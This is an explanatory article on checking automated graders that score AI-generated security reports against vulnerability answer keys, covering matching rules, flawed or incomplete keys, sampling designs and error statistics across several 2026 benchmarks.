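# Human spot checks of automated grading for AI-generated security reports

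## How security reports are graded automatically, and what a spot check tests

AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker do something the software should forbid) write reports of their results. To compare these systems, researchers build benchmarks. They run each system on software whose vulnerabilities experts have already listed, then measure how much of the list appears in the report. The list is the answer key, which many papers call ground truth. Each vulnerability claimed in a report is called a finding. A test campaign can produce thousands of findings, more than experts have time to read, so a program called an automated grader decides which of them match the answer key. An automated grader that is a language model is called a model judge.

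Automated graders make mistakes, and these affect the published scores. The usual safeguard is a spot check, in which people take a sample of the grader's decisions, judge the same cases themselves and compare the results. A spot check can reveal different things depending on what the grader decides, which varies considerably between benchmarks.

### From a report to a score

EthiBench, a scoring tool from the security company Ethiack, grades penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a running application with its owner's permission. The tool's software page, *From Controlled to the Wild*, gives a sample finding titled "SQL Injection in Login". The description explains that the login form pastes whatever the user types into a database query, and the steps to reproduce show how a crafted username gets an attacker in without a valid password.

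Some AI systems write their findings in this itemised form. Others produce one long report, which a language model must split into separate findings before grading. If a vulnerability is lost in this step, it never reaches the grader, so checking the grader won't reveal the omission. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, the paper behind EthiBench, had to do this for one of the three systems they tested. They used one model to extract the findings and a second to verify that the report supported each of them.

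EthiBench then uses a model judge to decide, yes or no, whether each finding describes the same vulnerability as each answer-key entry. The answer key for vuln-bank, a deliberately insecure banking application, has 60 entries, so a report with 40 findings requires 2,400 answers. Because several findings may describe one vulnerability, the tool resolves the yes answers into final matches before counting.

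The count gives two scores, recall and precision. Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities that a system's reports contain. Precision is the share of items in a group that are correct, so it means little unless the group is specified. EthiBench calculates precision as the number of matched findings divided by the total number of matched and unmatched findings, excluding duplicates.

### Rules, execution and model judges

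The middle step of that route, the comparison, does not need a language model. Block's *Proof, Not Promises*, an engineering post from the payments company, describes a tool named benchmrk that grades code scanners by fixed rules. Each entry in its answer key lists the files and lines where a flaw appears, along with the labels a scanner could reasonably give it from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. A finding counts as an exact match, with confidence 1.0, if its lines overlap with the entry's and its label is one of those listed. Findings with overlapping lines and a related label get between 0.75 and 0.95. Confidence falls further as the lines get farther apart, and findings with overlapping lines but an unrelated label get only 0.2.

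benchmrk's appeal is that it always gives the same input the same score. Block rules out a model judge on principle: "We were not going to evaluate a stochastic scanner with a stochastic evaluator." But benchmrk can only read findings in one of two structured formats, with locations and labels already included, and a location is an unreliable proxy for a flaw.

Block's own case shows how such a rule misses matches. A web application had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let an attacker run code in a victim's browser session. Engineers entered eight locations for the flaw in the answer key and scored three configurations of the scanner CodeQL, all of which got zero recall. A review showed that every configuration had reported the flaw, but at the definition of a small helper function instead of at the places that call it. Once the engineers added the definition's lines to the answer key,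 recall rose to 100% for all three.

Location rules can also accept wrong findings. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), for example, counts a match whenever the finding names the right file. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on SecPRBench, a benchmark they built from real code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. In 68% of the cases where a reviewer missed the vulnerability, it had reported on a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. That figure relies on a model judge's rejections, which the researchers did not recheck by hand. They also ran the reviewers on repaired versions of the same changes. A rule based on location alone would have credited about three in four of those reviews, even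 though the flaw was gone.

A grader can run code instead of interpreting text. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In Exploit mode, the AI system has to steal the funds, and the grader replays the system's transactions on an isolated test blockchain and checks where the money went. In Patch mode, the system has to repair the contract, and the grader runs tests to check that the contract still works and that the attack fails.

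Running an attack shows whether it works, but not always which vulnerability it used. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) hide a secret value that an AI system can read only by running code it has no permission to run. They call capturing this value necessary but not sufficient, because the system may have used an easier flaw than the one it was given. They therefore add an AI agent as a judge, which reads the record of the whole attempt. Grading by execution can also reject good work. *ExploitBench* (2026) requires an exploit to succeed in every round, and acknowledges that this rule gives too little credit to an exploit that works only some of the time.

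Most security reports explain a flaw, for example that an input reaches an operation without the check that should come between them, but contain nothing to run. Two correct reports of the same flaw can use different words and point to different lines. Conversely, Yang and colleagues found that their AI reviewers often wrote nearly identical findings for a flawed change and its repaired version, naming the same function and class of vulnerability. Text similarity, location and CWE labels all fail to distinguish such findings. The grader has to read the explanation and work out which failure it claims, and at the scale of a benchmark the grader is usually a language model.

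### Two ways to put the question to a judge

EVMbench uses a model judge in its Detect mode, where the AI system audits a set of contracts and writes a report. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran the benchmark with more systems in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* and describe how the judge works. For each known vulnerability, the judge is given the entire report and accepts the vulnerability if it appears anywhere in the report. The score is the share of known vulnerabilities that the judge accepts. Peng and colleagues used 120 known vulnerabilities (OpenAI's announcement counts 117), and the judge accepted 57 of them, or 47.5%, for their best system, Claude Opus 4.6.

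The grader therefore makes one decision per answer-key entry, however long the report is. A single false acceptance adds 0.83 percentage points to the score. Findings that match nothing in the answer key are never graded, so a system can pad its report with guesses without penalty. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether these extra findings are false alarms or real vulnerabilities that the human auditors missed. For this or a similar reason, *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, also measures precision, the fraction of reported findings that correctly identify a known vulnerability.

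EthiBench starts from the findings, and its judge can match one finding to several entries. Conde and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a vaguely worded finding can fit more than one entry and they would rather resolve the overlap later than discard a plausible match. They resolve it with maximum bipartite matching, a method from graph theory that selects the largest possible set of matches in which no finding or entry appears twice.

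This example has three invented findings and two entries. The judge accepted four matches between them. Double lines show the matches the algorithm keeps, and single lines show the ones it drops.

```
FINDINGS                                              ANSWER KEY

A  Login bypass with a crafted username  =====+====>  1  SQL injection, login form


|
B  Password check skipped with a quote   -----+


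|
C  User input reaches database queries   -----+


==========>  2  SQL injection, account search
```

Findings A and B both describe the flaw in the login form (entry 1). Finding C is so general that it fits either entry. Counting every finding that got a yes would give three detections for two vulnerabilities. A program that matched C to entry 1 first would leave nothing for A and B, and would record entry 2 as missed. The matching algorithm credits each entry once. It matches C to entry 2, which no other finding fits, matches A to entry 1, and sets B aside as a duplicate (it could equally have kept B and set A aside).

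The judge's errors do not all affect the score equally. If the judge wrongly answered no for the pair of B and entry 1, the score would not change, because A also covers that entry. A wrong no for C and entry 2 would halve the recall. An error rate over pairs is therefore different from the error in the score, and both differ from an error rate over EVMbench's accept-or-reject decisions. Anyone reporting a spot check has to state which of these they sampled.

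### One example with 1,000 findings

The measures are easier to tell apart in an example where the truth is known. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings, and a model judge decides whether each one matches an entry in the answer key. The judge accepts 150 and rejects 850. Experts then review all 1,000, taking as much time as they need, and we treat their verdicts as correct.

| | Experts: match | Experts: no match | Total |
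|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Judge rejects | 34 | 816 | 850 |
| Total | 178 | 822 | 1,000 |

The 6 are false matches, in which the judge accepted a finding that does not describe the known vulnerability. The 34 are missed matches, in which the judge rejected a finding that does describe it. The agreement rate is the share of decisions on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, here (144 + 816) / 1,000, or 96%.

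That sounds excellent, but agreement is cheap when most findings match nothing. A judge that rejected everything without reading it would agree with the experts 82.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the judge accepted 15% of findings at random and the experts 17.8%, they would both accept 0.15 × 0.178 = 2.7% and both reject 0.85 × 0.822 = 69.9%, which makes 72.5% agreement by luck. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that could remain above chance:

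κ = (0.96 − 0.7254) / (1 − 0.7254) ≈ 0.85

The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly consider 0.85 very good.

Yet the judge missed 34 of the 178 findings that truly match, or 19%. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows this. The judge is wrong in 4% of its acceptances (6 of 150) and 4% of its rejections (34 of 850). Because it rejects far more findings than it accepts, 4% of its rejections is a large number compared with the few true matches. Real judges can also have different error rates for the two verdicts. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that human reviewers found errors in 1.5% of its judge's match verdicts and 9.0% of its mismatch verdicts.

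A published kappa of 0.85 can go with a much smaller loss than in the invented example. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write rules for code scanners, compares a model judge with the majority of three human raters on 600 decisions and reports a pooled kappa of 0.85. Adding up its tables gives 92.7% agreement, lower than in the invented example, but the judge failed to confirm only 21 of the 332 cases that the humans marked positive, about 6%. Kappa depends on the balance between positives and negatives, which is roughly even in *CheckerBench*. The decisions concern scanner warnings and the quality of submissions, so the percentages are weak evidence about matching findings to an answer key. For either task, though, readers need the four counts behind a kappa to interpret it.

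The effect of the judge's errors on the benchmark score depends on the answer key. Suppose the key has 200 entries and no two findings describe the same one. The judge's verdicts then give a recall of 150 / 200 = 75%, while the true recall is 178 / 200 = 89%, so the score is 14 points too low. A spot check of only the accepted findings would make the judge look accurate, because their precision is 144 / 150 = 96%, but it would miss the wrongly rejected findings that lower the score.

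Reviewers check a random sample rather than all 1,000 findings. They might draw 100 of the 850 rejected findings and discover 4 true matches. They would then estimate that 4% of the rejected findings are true matches, but another draw could easily have contained 2 or 7. To express this uncertainty, they can calculate a 95% interval. The standard exact calculation gives a range from 1.1% to 9.9%, or about 9 to 84 missed matches among the 850 rejections. The 95% means that if reviewers repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

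*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* gives 95% intervals for its detection scores, computed by resampling the results 10,000 times. Resampling a judge's verdicts shows how much the score would vary with a different draw of results, but it does not correct wrong verdicts. If a judge missed one match in five every time, the interval would still be calculated around the wrong score.

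### Three questions that are easy to run together

The example concerned only whether the grader applies the matching rule correctly. Two other questions look similar but need different evidence: whether the answer key is right, and whether a finding is a real vulnerability, regardless of what the answer key contains.

A spot check tests only whether the grader applied the rule correctly. The reviewer and the judge work from the same answer-key entry, so if the entry names the wrong function, both will reject a finding that names the right one, and this will count as a success in the agreement rate. In Block's cross-site scripting case, the fault was also in the answer key. The program had compared the line numbers correctly, but the key listed too few lines.

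A grading tool can correctly reject a finding for not matching the answer key, yet the finding may still be true. Yang and colleagues point out that their reference does not list every vulnerability in a code change. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review the unmatched findings and add any real vulnerabilities to the answer key, after which the tool can score everything again.

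*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), which introduces the auditing tool Creed, checks the judge, the answer key and the findings separately. To check the judge, the researchers verified by hand every finding it had marked as a match. This keeps false matches from inflating recall, but missed matches could still lower it. To check the answer key, they read 60 functions that developers had changed while fixing known vulnerabilities, and threw out 10 because the flaw was somewhere else. They then took the first finding that Creed reported for each of the 50 remaining functions. The answer key confirmed 23 of these findings, and the researchers judged 14 of the other 27 to be genuine vulnerabilities that the key did not contain. Precision for these first findings is thus 46% if only answer-key matches count and 74% if the 14 others count too. The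 two figures could differ this much even if the judge made no mistakes, because the answer key is incomplete.

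## Deciding what counts as a match and checking the answer key

Reviewers can call a grader's decision wrong only if they know what counts as a match. Suppose the answer key lists an SQL injection in a login form, and a system reports an SQL injection on the search page of the same application. The grader accepts the finding and the reviewer rejects it. The grader is right if the benchmark credits any finding of the right type, but wrong if it credits only the listed flaw. If nobody has written down which rule applies, the two are disagreeing about the rule, yet the results count the case as a grader error.

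The matching rule also has to be written before the checking starts. Someone who writes it after seeing the judge's verdicts will tend to settle doubtful cases the judge's way, which will inflate the agreement rate. It is safer to draft the rule, test it on a few findings outside the sample, fix anything unclear, and then leave it unchanged.

Human reviewers need a fuller definition of a match than the judge's prompt provides. EthiBench's prompt asks whether a finding and an answer-key entry "represent the same vulnerability" and warns against deciding on wording alone. Conde and colleagues do not specify in the prompt whether the two must agree on location, cause or both, so a reviewer who had only the prompt would have to decide which to require.

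Even a test with known answers can have mistakes in its answer key. Peng and colleagues tested three judge models on EVMbench's grading task using altered audit reports. Some alterations were slight enough that a judge should still accept the report, and others were large enough that it should reject it. All three models accepted one report that was meant to be rejected. Peng and colleagues attributed this to the test, because the altered finding still closely resembled the real vulnerability. If they are right, the test drew the line between a match and a non-match in the wrong place.

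### What the rule has to settle

Two experts can correctly give the same flaw different numbers from CWE, which numbers every kind of weakness. Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, describes a benchmark from the data company Appen and gives the example of an attack that injects code into a web page template. This attack fits both CWE-94, for code injection in general, and CWE-1336, for template engines. Appen therefore sorts the labels into families and accepts any label from the right family. Requiring the exact label would change F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 12 percentage points.

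Appen also requires the right file and, where the key records them, the right function and endpoint (the address where a web application receives requests). A location rule needs to cover flaws that touch several places. In Block's cross-site scripting case, the scanner reported the flaw in a helper function while the key listed the code that called it, and either location was defensible.

The root cause is the mistake that makes the attack possible. To test whether a finding and an answer-key entry share a root cause, a reviewer can ask whether the fix for the entry would also remove the problem in the finding. This test can give the wrong answer when a developer rewrites a whole function and removes several flaws at once, but it rules out most findings that only sound like the entry.

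Conditions for exploitation cover who can attack and what must be true for the attack to work. For example, CVE-2026-2010 is a flaw in the payment code of PublicCMS. The function that cancels a payment checks the payment's status and the site it belongs to, but not whether it belongs to the person cancelling, so one user of a site can cancel another's payment. If a finding correctly identifies the missing ownership check but wrongly states that outsiders with no account can cancel payments, the matching rule needs to specify whether it still counts as a match.

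When two reports describe the same known flaw, it is better to record the match and the repetition separately. The second report still describes the flaw, so a reviewer who marks it "no match" because an earlier report already matched that entry will record an error that the judge did not make. Conde and colleagues warn that some of the duplicates EthiBench counts may be reports of different flaws that the answer key describes too vaguely to tell apart.

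One finding may cover several entries in the answer key. EVMbench's judge checks the whole report for each entry, so a general remark that a contract never checks its callers could earn credit for every missing check in the key. EthiBench would match that remark to one entry at most. That limit is fair for a vague finding, but it gives too little credit for a precise one that identifies a shared cause if the key lists each consequence separately.

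### One login flaw under two rules

Snyk (2026), a security company with its own code scanner, used a very loose matching rule in its benchmark VulnBench JS. It ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with 44 findings from its scanner. A model's finding earns credit if it has the same vulnerability type as a reference finding, even if the file, the line and the path that the attacker's input takes through the program all differ.

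*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the study that introduced Creed, sets a much stricter rule. A finding has to explain the root cause and the conditions under which the flaw causes harm. Both must fit the public description of the vulnerability, the developer's message accompanying the fix, and the changed code.

One of the study's cases shows what the difference amounts to. CVE-2026-25222 is a flaw in the sign-in function of PolarLearn. The function gives the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, which is standard practice for hiding who has an account. But it takes a different route to that error:

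```
unknown address  -->  return error

known address    -->  hash the password  -->  wrong password  -->  return same error
```

Hashing, the calculation that scrambles a password before comparison, takes time, so an attacker can submit an address with any password and measure how long the response takes. A slower error suggests that the address has an account.

The table applies Snyk's rule to a function from elsewhere that Snyk never scored, and the three findings are invented. If a rule compares only the type of flaw, the result depends on how the answer key classifies the flaw. The table shows a broad category, "authentication weakness", and a narrow one, "user enumeration", which usually means discovering which accounts exist. It assumes that the broad category includes the narrow one.

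| Finding | Type alone, broad category | Type alone, narrow category | Root cause and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in responds more slowly for registered addresses, because only then does it hash the password | Match | Match | Match |
| Sign-in has weak authentication and sets no limit on password guesses | Match | No match | No match |
| Sign-in gives different error messages for unknown users and wrong passwords | Match | Match | No match |

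The finding about password guesses might be worth fixing, but limiting guesses would leave the timing difference in place. Whether it earns credit under the type rule depends on how somebody classified the flaw when compiling the key. The finding about error messages is worse, because it names the right type, function and harm but is false. The messages are identical. Appen's location requirements would not catch this error either. A developer who followed up the finding would find nothing to change, and the leak would remain.

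The choice of rule could also have changed the study's result. The tools compared with Creed reported common authentication weaknesses in this function, but none identified the timing difference, so only Creed got credit. Under a type rule with a broad category, the other tools could have earned the same point.

The strict rule is harder to apply when a finding includes only the claim that sign-in may reveal which users exist. With no cause given, the finding contradicts nothing in the evidence, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about it unless the rule explicitly counts a missing explanation as no match. But a strict rule doesn't necessarily lead to disagreement. The two specialists who later checked Creed's judge gave identical verdicts on all 50 findings they read.

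Snyk calls its scorer lenient and expects a stricter one to lower the models' scores. Its best configuration reached an F1 of 75.4%, which Snyk presents as agreement with its scanner, not as accuracy. To measure whether a model repeated its findings across runs, Snyk used a stricter rule that counted two findings as the same only if type, file and line all matched. Under that rule, 80 of the 161 distinct findings outside the reference set appeared in only one of five runs. Some of this instability may come from the rule, since a finding that moved by one line between runs would count as new. Snyk acknowledges that other choices would change the percentages.

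A strict rule also has drawbacks. Conde and colleagues warn that an overly specific entry can build in assumptions about how a tester should discover or describe the flaw, and the judge will then reject a valid finding that was discovered or described differently. An entry for PolarLearn that gave a measured delay in milliseconds would be too specific in this way. If the entry said only "authentication problem in sign-in", the judge could accept a report of a different flaw.

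A match on root cause does not prove that a system recognised the flaw in the code it was given. The Creed researchers also ran their tool on the repaired version of each function. For 6 of the 39 functions where the judge had accepted a finding, the tool produced a matching finding after the repair as well. Those 6 descriptions fit the known vulnerability, but Creed would apparently have given them whether or not the flaw was present.

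### Entries that do not belong in the key

The strict rule compares findings with evidence about a known flaw, so any mistake in that evidence carries over into the grading. Creed's answer key began with 2,751 disclosed vulnerabilities and the code changes that fixed them. A program kept a function only if the fix changed no other function, or if the public description named the function or its file. That left 903 functions. The Creed researchers read a random sample of 60 by hand and discarded 10, which either called the faulty function or had merely been changed in the same fix.

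Ten of the 60 entries, or one in six, were wrong even after a careful automatic filter. At that rate, the full set of 903 would contain about 150 bad entries. If those 10 had stayed in the benchmark, a perfect system could have scored at most 50 out of 60 (83%), and Creed's recall would have fallen from 78% to 65%, assuming it matched none of them. A spot check of the judge would not have revealed these errors in the answer key.

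Entries written by experts can be wrong too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench's answer key two weeks after the benchmark came out. It looked only at audits from after August 2025, which the tested models were less likely to have seen in training. It concluded that at least four entries rated high severity describe attacks that do not work.

| Contract | Attack in the answer key | OpenZeppelin's objection |
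|---|---|---|
| Fee exchange | Call the withdrawal function again before the first call has finished, and drain the pool | Every nested call still reduces the attacker's balance, and overdrawing it undoes all the withdrawals |
| Payment channel | Reuse a signed payment voucher on another network | The signature covers the identity of the network |
| Payment channel | Push a subtraction below zero so that it wraps around to a huge number | The compiler version in use halts the transaction instead |
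| Stablecoin exchange | Cancel one order twice and collect two refunds | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails a check |

OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI security products, so it is not neutral. But its objections are specific enough for others to test. The objection about subtraction depends only on the compiler version, and that entry's proof of concept assumes the behaviour of an older version. OpenZeppelin wants every entry to come with an attack that others can reproduce. OpenAI says it confirmed exploitability for the Patch tasks and that experts and automated agents did general quality control.

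The four bad entries can't be used to calculate an error rate, because OpenZeppelin doesn't report how many entries it reviewed. All four come from the security audits of Tempo, a payments blockchain, while most of EVMbench comes from public audit contests. Peng and colleagues date roughly 36 of the 40 audits to before August 2025, so the review probably covered only a handful of them. Four bad entries is a poor result for so small a part of the answer key, but it is little evidence about the rest.

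Four entries out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points. In the rerun by Peng and colleagues, a system that lost four matches while the others kept theirs could drop from joint sixth place to joint thirteenth. The disputed entries also raise recall for a system that reports the impossible attack and lower it for one that correctly treats the subtraction as safe. A reviewer who only compares the report of that attack with the entry will confirm the match.

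OpenAI's announcement does not mention OpenZeppelin's review or explain why its count is 117 rather than the 120 reported in Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* (2026), published the day after the launch. The three missing entries may be unrelated to the four disputed ones.

### Real vulnerabilities that the key lacks

Missing entries cause the opposite problem, because correct findings then look like false alarms. In each of two VulnBench JS applications, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that was not on the reference list. In the first, the code puts user input into a database query, but the function that receives the query only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is nothing to attack. In the second, the code that deletes a to-do item sends its query to a real database, and Snyk regards the finding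 as a likely gap in its own scanner. The scorer counted both findings against the models.

Careful construction reduces such gaps. For Appen's key, two experts reviewed each application independently, and a third settled their disagreements and looked for vulnerabilities both had missed. Even so, Sinanan-Singh says that unmatched findings may be real and plans to have penetration testers verify all of them. Part of the problem is deciding what the key should cover. Appen's key lists 141 vulnerabilities for 41 applications from one public collection, an average of about 3.4 each. Conde and colleagues list 20 for a single application from the same collection. That application may be unusually vulnerable or absent from Appen's set, but the two teams may also differ over which vulnerabilities to include.

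A reviewer who can answer only "match" or "no match" cannot record any of this. The form below keeps the questions apart.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What is this finding? | Matches the entry / Real but not in the key / False / Cannot tell |
| If it does not match, what differs? | Type / Location / Root cause / Conditions |
| Does it repeat another finding? | No / Yes (give its number) |
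| Is the entry itself at fault? | No / Not a real vulnerability / Wrong location / Too vague / Too narrow |
| What settled the answer? | File and line, test result or code of the fix |

The reviewer should choose "matches the entry" even when the entry looks wrong, and report the fault further down. A finding that repeats one of the disputed Tempo attacks would get both a match and a fault report, so that errors in the key are recorded separately from errors by the judge. Before choosing "real but not in the key", the reviewer needs to check the whole key, since a finding that doesn't match one entry may match another.

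For measuring the judge's errors, a finding marked "real but not in the key" or "false" is one the judge should have rejected. For measuring how often a system's findings are real, "real but not in the key" counts as real. The results should show the cases marked "cannot tell" and give the rate twice, once with all of those cases counted one way and once with all of them counted the other way.

On the form, the review of Creed's 50 first findings would record 23 that match the entry, 14 that are real but not in the key and 13 that are false. Counting the 14 as correct raises precision from 46% to 74%. The reviewers were the tool's own developers, but 11 of the 14 had already received fixes, which is some outside confirmation. The researchers were still preparing to disclose the other three. If a sceptical reader marked those three "cannot tell", precision would lie between 68% and 74%. These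 results can't safely be extended to findings further down Creed's lists, where the share of real vulnerabilities could be quite different.

The 13 false findings also show that reviewers need to see the code around a function. In ten of them, Creed correctly identified how the function could fail, but code elsewhere in the program prevented the failure. In only three did Creed overlook a safeguard inside the function itself. Reviewers who read only the function could have accepted all ten, which would have put measured precision at 94%. If the surrounding code is unavailable, "cannot tell" is the right answer for such a finding.

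### Updating the key and regrading every system

Conde and colleagues would review unmatched findings periodically rather than after every experiment. They would focus on new types of unmatched finding and on answer key entries that repeatedly match several findings at once, which experts should rewrite if the wording is too vague. They expect to need fewer reviews as the key for an application matures.

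When reviewers add entries to the answer key, every system in the comparison has to be regraded. Suppose systems X and Y have each matched 30 of 60 entries, for a recall of 50%. Reviewers read X's unmatched findings, confirm six real vulnerabilities and add them to the key. X now has 36 of 66, or 54.5%. If Y keeps its old score, X appears to be ahead by 4.5 points. But Y may also have reported four of the six, which the judge rejected because the key had no entries for them. In that case, regrading gives Y 34 of 66, or 51.5%. Even this comparison favours X, because nobody has read Y's unmatched findings. Reviewers should therefore draw the unmatched findings they read from all the systems.

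Removing entries from the answer key can also raise or lower a model's score, even though its reports stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 57 of 120 entries on EVMbench (47.5%). Dropping the four disputed entries would lower its recall to 45.7% (53 of 116) if it had matched all four, or raise it to 49.1% (57 of 116) if it had matched none.

Regrading takes much less work than running the systems again, if the evaluators have kept the reports. In EthiBench's design, adding six entries to the answer key requires 240 new answers from the judge for a report of 40 findings. The program must then redo the one-to-one matching for the whole report, because a finding matched to an old entry may now be matched to a new one. Rewriting an entry requires new answers for every finding, and human verdicts on the old wording no longer apply.

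Published scores need the version of the answer key beside them. OpenAI's announcement reports an Exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, while Peng and colleagues cite 72.2% from the official EVMbench paper. Neither source explains the difference. Version numbers would at least show whether the key had changed between the two scores.

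## Choosing which decisions to check and reviewing them

Once people have written a matching rule and checked the answer key, they can start reviewing the judge's decisions. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 150 of 1,000 findings and rejected 850. Six acceptances and 34 rejections were wrong, but the reviewers don't know that yet. They have time to read perhaps 100 or 200 findings, so what they can learn depends on which ones they pick.

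### Five ways to draw the sample

| Findings that people review | What they can estimate | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample of all decisions | Every error rate, with no weighting | Rare errors with any precision, unless the sample is large |
| Separate random samples of accepted and rejected findings | The error rate of each verdict and, after weighting, everything else | Overall rates, if they skip the weighting |
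| Every accepted finding | The number of false matches, with no sampling error | Missed matches |
| A hand-picked set, half matches and half non-matches | Error rates on true matches and on non-matches, if the picks are typical | How many acceptances are correct in real use |
| Borderline cases | Where the matching rule is unclear | Any error rate |

A single random sample is the simplest to analyse. A draw of 100 from the example would contain about 18 true matches. The judge would have missed three or four of them, and any estimate of how often it misses a match would depend on those few cases. True matches are even scarcer for a grader that decides on pairs. If 30 of the 2,400 pairs in the earlier EthiBench example truly match, 100 random pairs will contain one or two of them, and reviewers will spend most of their time on obvious non-matches, such as an SQL injection paired with a weak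 password.

Sampling each type of outcome separately lets reviewers decide how many findings to read from each. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, used this design to check an AI agent that tests whether functions labelled vulnerable in three public datasets really are, by attacking them. The agent confirmed 20,510 labels, corrected 6,819 and left most of the remaining 8,520 undecided. Zhang and Chen randomly sampled 581 decisions, drawing from each type of outcome within each dataset, and reviewed them without seeing what the agent had decided. They upheld 90% to 92% of the sampled confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99.0% of the corrections. Because each group had its own random sample, these rates can be applied to the whole group, so roughly 1,600 to 2,100 of the 20,510 confirmations would probably fail the same review.

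Reading all 150 accepted findings is manageable, but it won't uncover the 34 missed matches. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether cheaper models can rediscover vulnerabilities that AI systems found, suggests how many matches a set of rejected findings can contain. Its pipeline runs up to three rounds of automated triage before a judge model grades the remaining findings. The researchers later sent the judge 645 findings that the full triage had rejected but a shorter one would have kept. The judge rated 70 as full matches and another 28 as partial matches. These counts are rough because they also come from a model, but checking only the accepted findings would have missed all of them.

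Borderline cases, where the judge reports low confidence or changes its answer when asked again, are good for finding gaps in the matching rule. In *VulInstruct* (2025), which presents a method for detecting vulnerabilities with language models, human evaluators and a GPT-5 judge disagreed on 9 of 50 cases. The researchers traced the disagreements to two main causes. In some cases, developers had fixed a flaw upstream of where it did its damage, so even experts struggled to say which branch of the code was vulnerable. In others, the CWE labels were too broad or wrong, such as an out-of-bounds write labelled as an out-of-bounds read.

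An error rate from cases chosen for being difficult can't be applied to ordinary findings. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on testing language-model applications before release, people regularly review low-confidence outputs, but the measure of agreement comes from a separate sample of 20 failed and 40 passed cases.

### Weighting separate samples

Separate samples over-represent one of the piles, and the analysis has to undo this. Let A be the number of accepted findings and R the number of rejected ones. Let f be the share of sampled acceptances that are false matches, and m the share of sampled rejections that are missed matches. Then:

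overall error rate = (A × f + R × m) / (A + R)

share of true matches the judge caught = A × (1 − f) / [A × (1 − f) + R × m]

Suppose reviewers of the 1,000 findings read 100 from each pile and discover 4 false matches and 4 missed matches. Each sampled acceptance stands for 1.5 findings and each sampled rejection for 8.5, so the formula gives 144 / (144 + 34), meaning the judge catches 81% of true matches. Using the raw sample counts would wrongly give 96%, since the judge accepted 96 of the 100 true matches among the 200 sampled findings.

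The overall error rate is 4% with or without weights only because both verdicts happen to be wrong equally often. If the judge instead had the error rates from *Beyond True or False*, 1.5% for match verdicts and 9.0% for mismatch verdicts, pooling two equal samples would give an estimate of about 5%, but the weighted rate would be nearly 8%.

### Why a balanced test set flatters a judge

A developer may prefer to test the judge on known cases, half of them matches and half not. Such a set has plenty of true matches, so it is an efficient way to measure how the judge treats each kind. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, includes a human evaluation on 50 matching and 52 non-matching pairs. The kappa between its two annotators was 0.73 on the matches and 0.89 on the non-matches. The pooled kappa was higher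 than either, at 0.90.

The judge's acceptances may not be as reliable in the benchmark as they were in the test set. Suppose a judge rejects 4% of true matches and accepts 4% of non-matches. (These rates are shares of the true matches and non-matches, while f and m are shares of the findings the judge accepted or rejected.) The table shows the results of applying this judge to two sets of 1,000 findings.

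| | Half the findings match | 13% of the findings match |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 500 | 130 |
| True matches the judge accepts | 480 | 125 |
| Non-matches | 500 | 870 |
| Non-matches the judge accepts | 20 | 35 |
| Share of acceptances that are correct | 96% | 78% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but the second has far more findings that it could wrongly accept and fewer that it could rightly accept. As a result, more than one in five of its acceptances is false, compared with one in 25 in the developer's test. The 13% figure is realistic, since it is close to the share of findings that matched in the Creed evaluation.

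A balanced set is still useful if its users report the two error rates separately and use them to calculate the expected precision at the real benchmark's share of matches. They should also check where the cases came from. People who pick examples by hand tend to pick clear ones, so the judge may do worse in practice.

### The check of Creed's judge

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the study behind Creed, combined a simple random sample with a review of every accepted finding. Two PhD students in security labelled 50 sampled findings from all five tools in the comparison. They worked independently, without seeing the judge's decisions, and gave the same answer on all 50. The judge agreed with them on 48 and rejected two true matches. The researchers found one false match among all the findings the judge had accepted.

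The study reports that the judge agreed with the students on 96% of the 50 sampled findings. This figure does not show what share of the true matches the judge missed, which also depends on how many of the 50 it accepted. The study does not give that number, but its other figures allow an estimate. The five tools reported 912 findings and earned credit for 122 detections, counting a vulnerability once for each tool that found it. If each detection came from one accepted finding, the judge accepted about 13% of all findings, or about 7 of the 50. Adding the two it wrongly rejected gives about 9 true matches, so the judge missed about 22% of them. By the same estimate, a judge that rejected every finding would have agreed with the students on 41 of the 50.

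The figure of 7 could be too low, because several accepted findings may describe the same vulnerability. It could also be too high, because the sample may have included findings from the repaired versions of the functions, few of which should match. Two errors are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. The two checks do suggest that this judge errs towards strictness, with one false match among at least 122 acceptances and two missed matches in a sample of only 50 findings.

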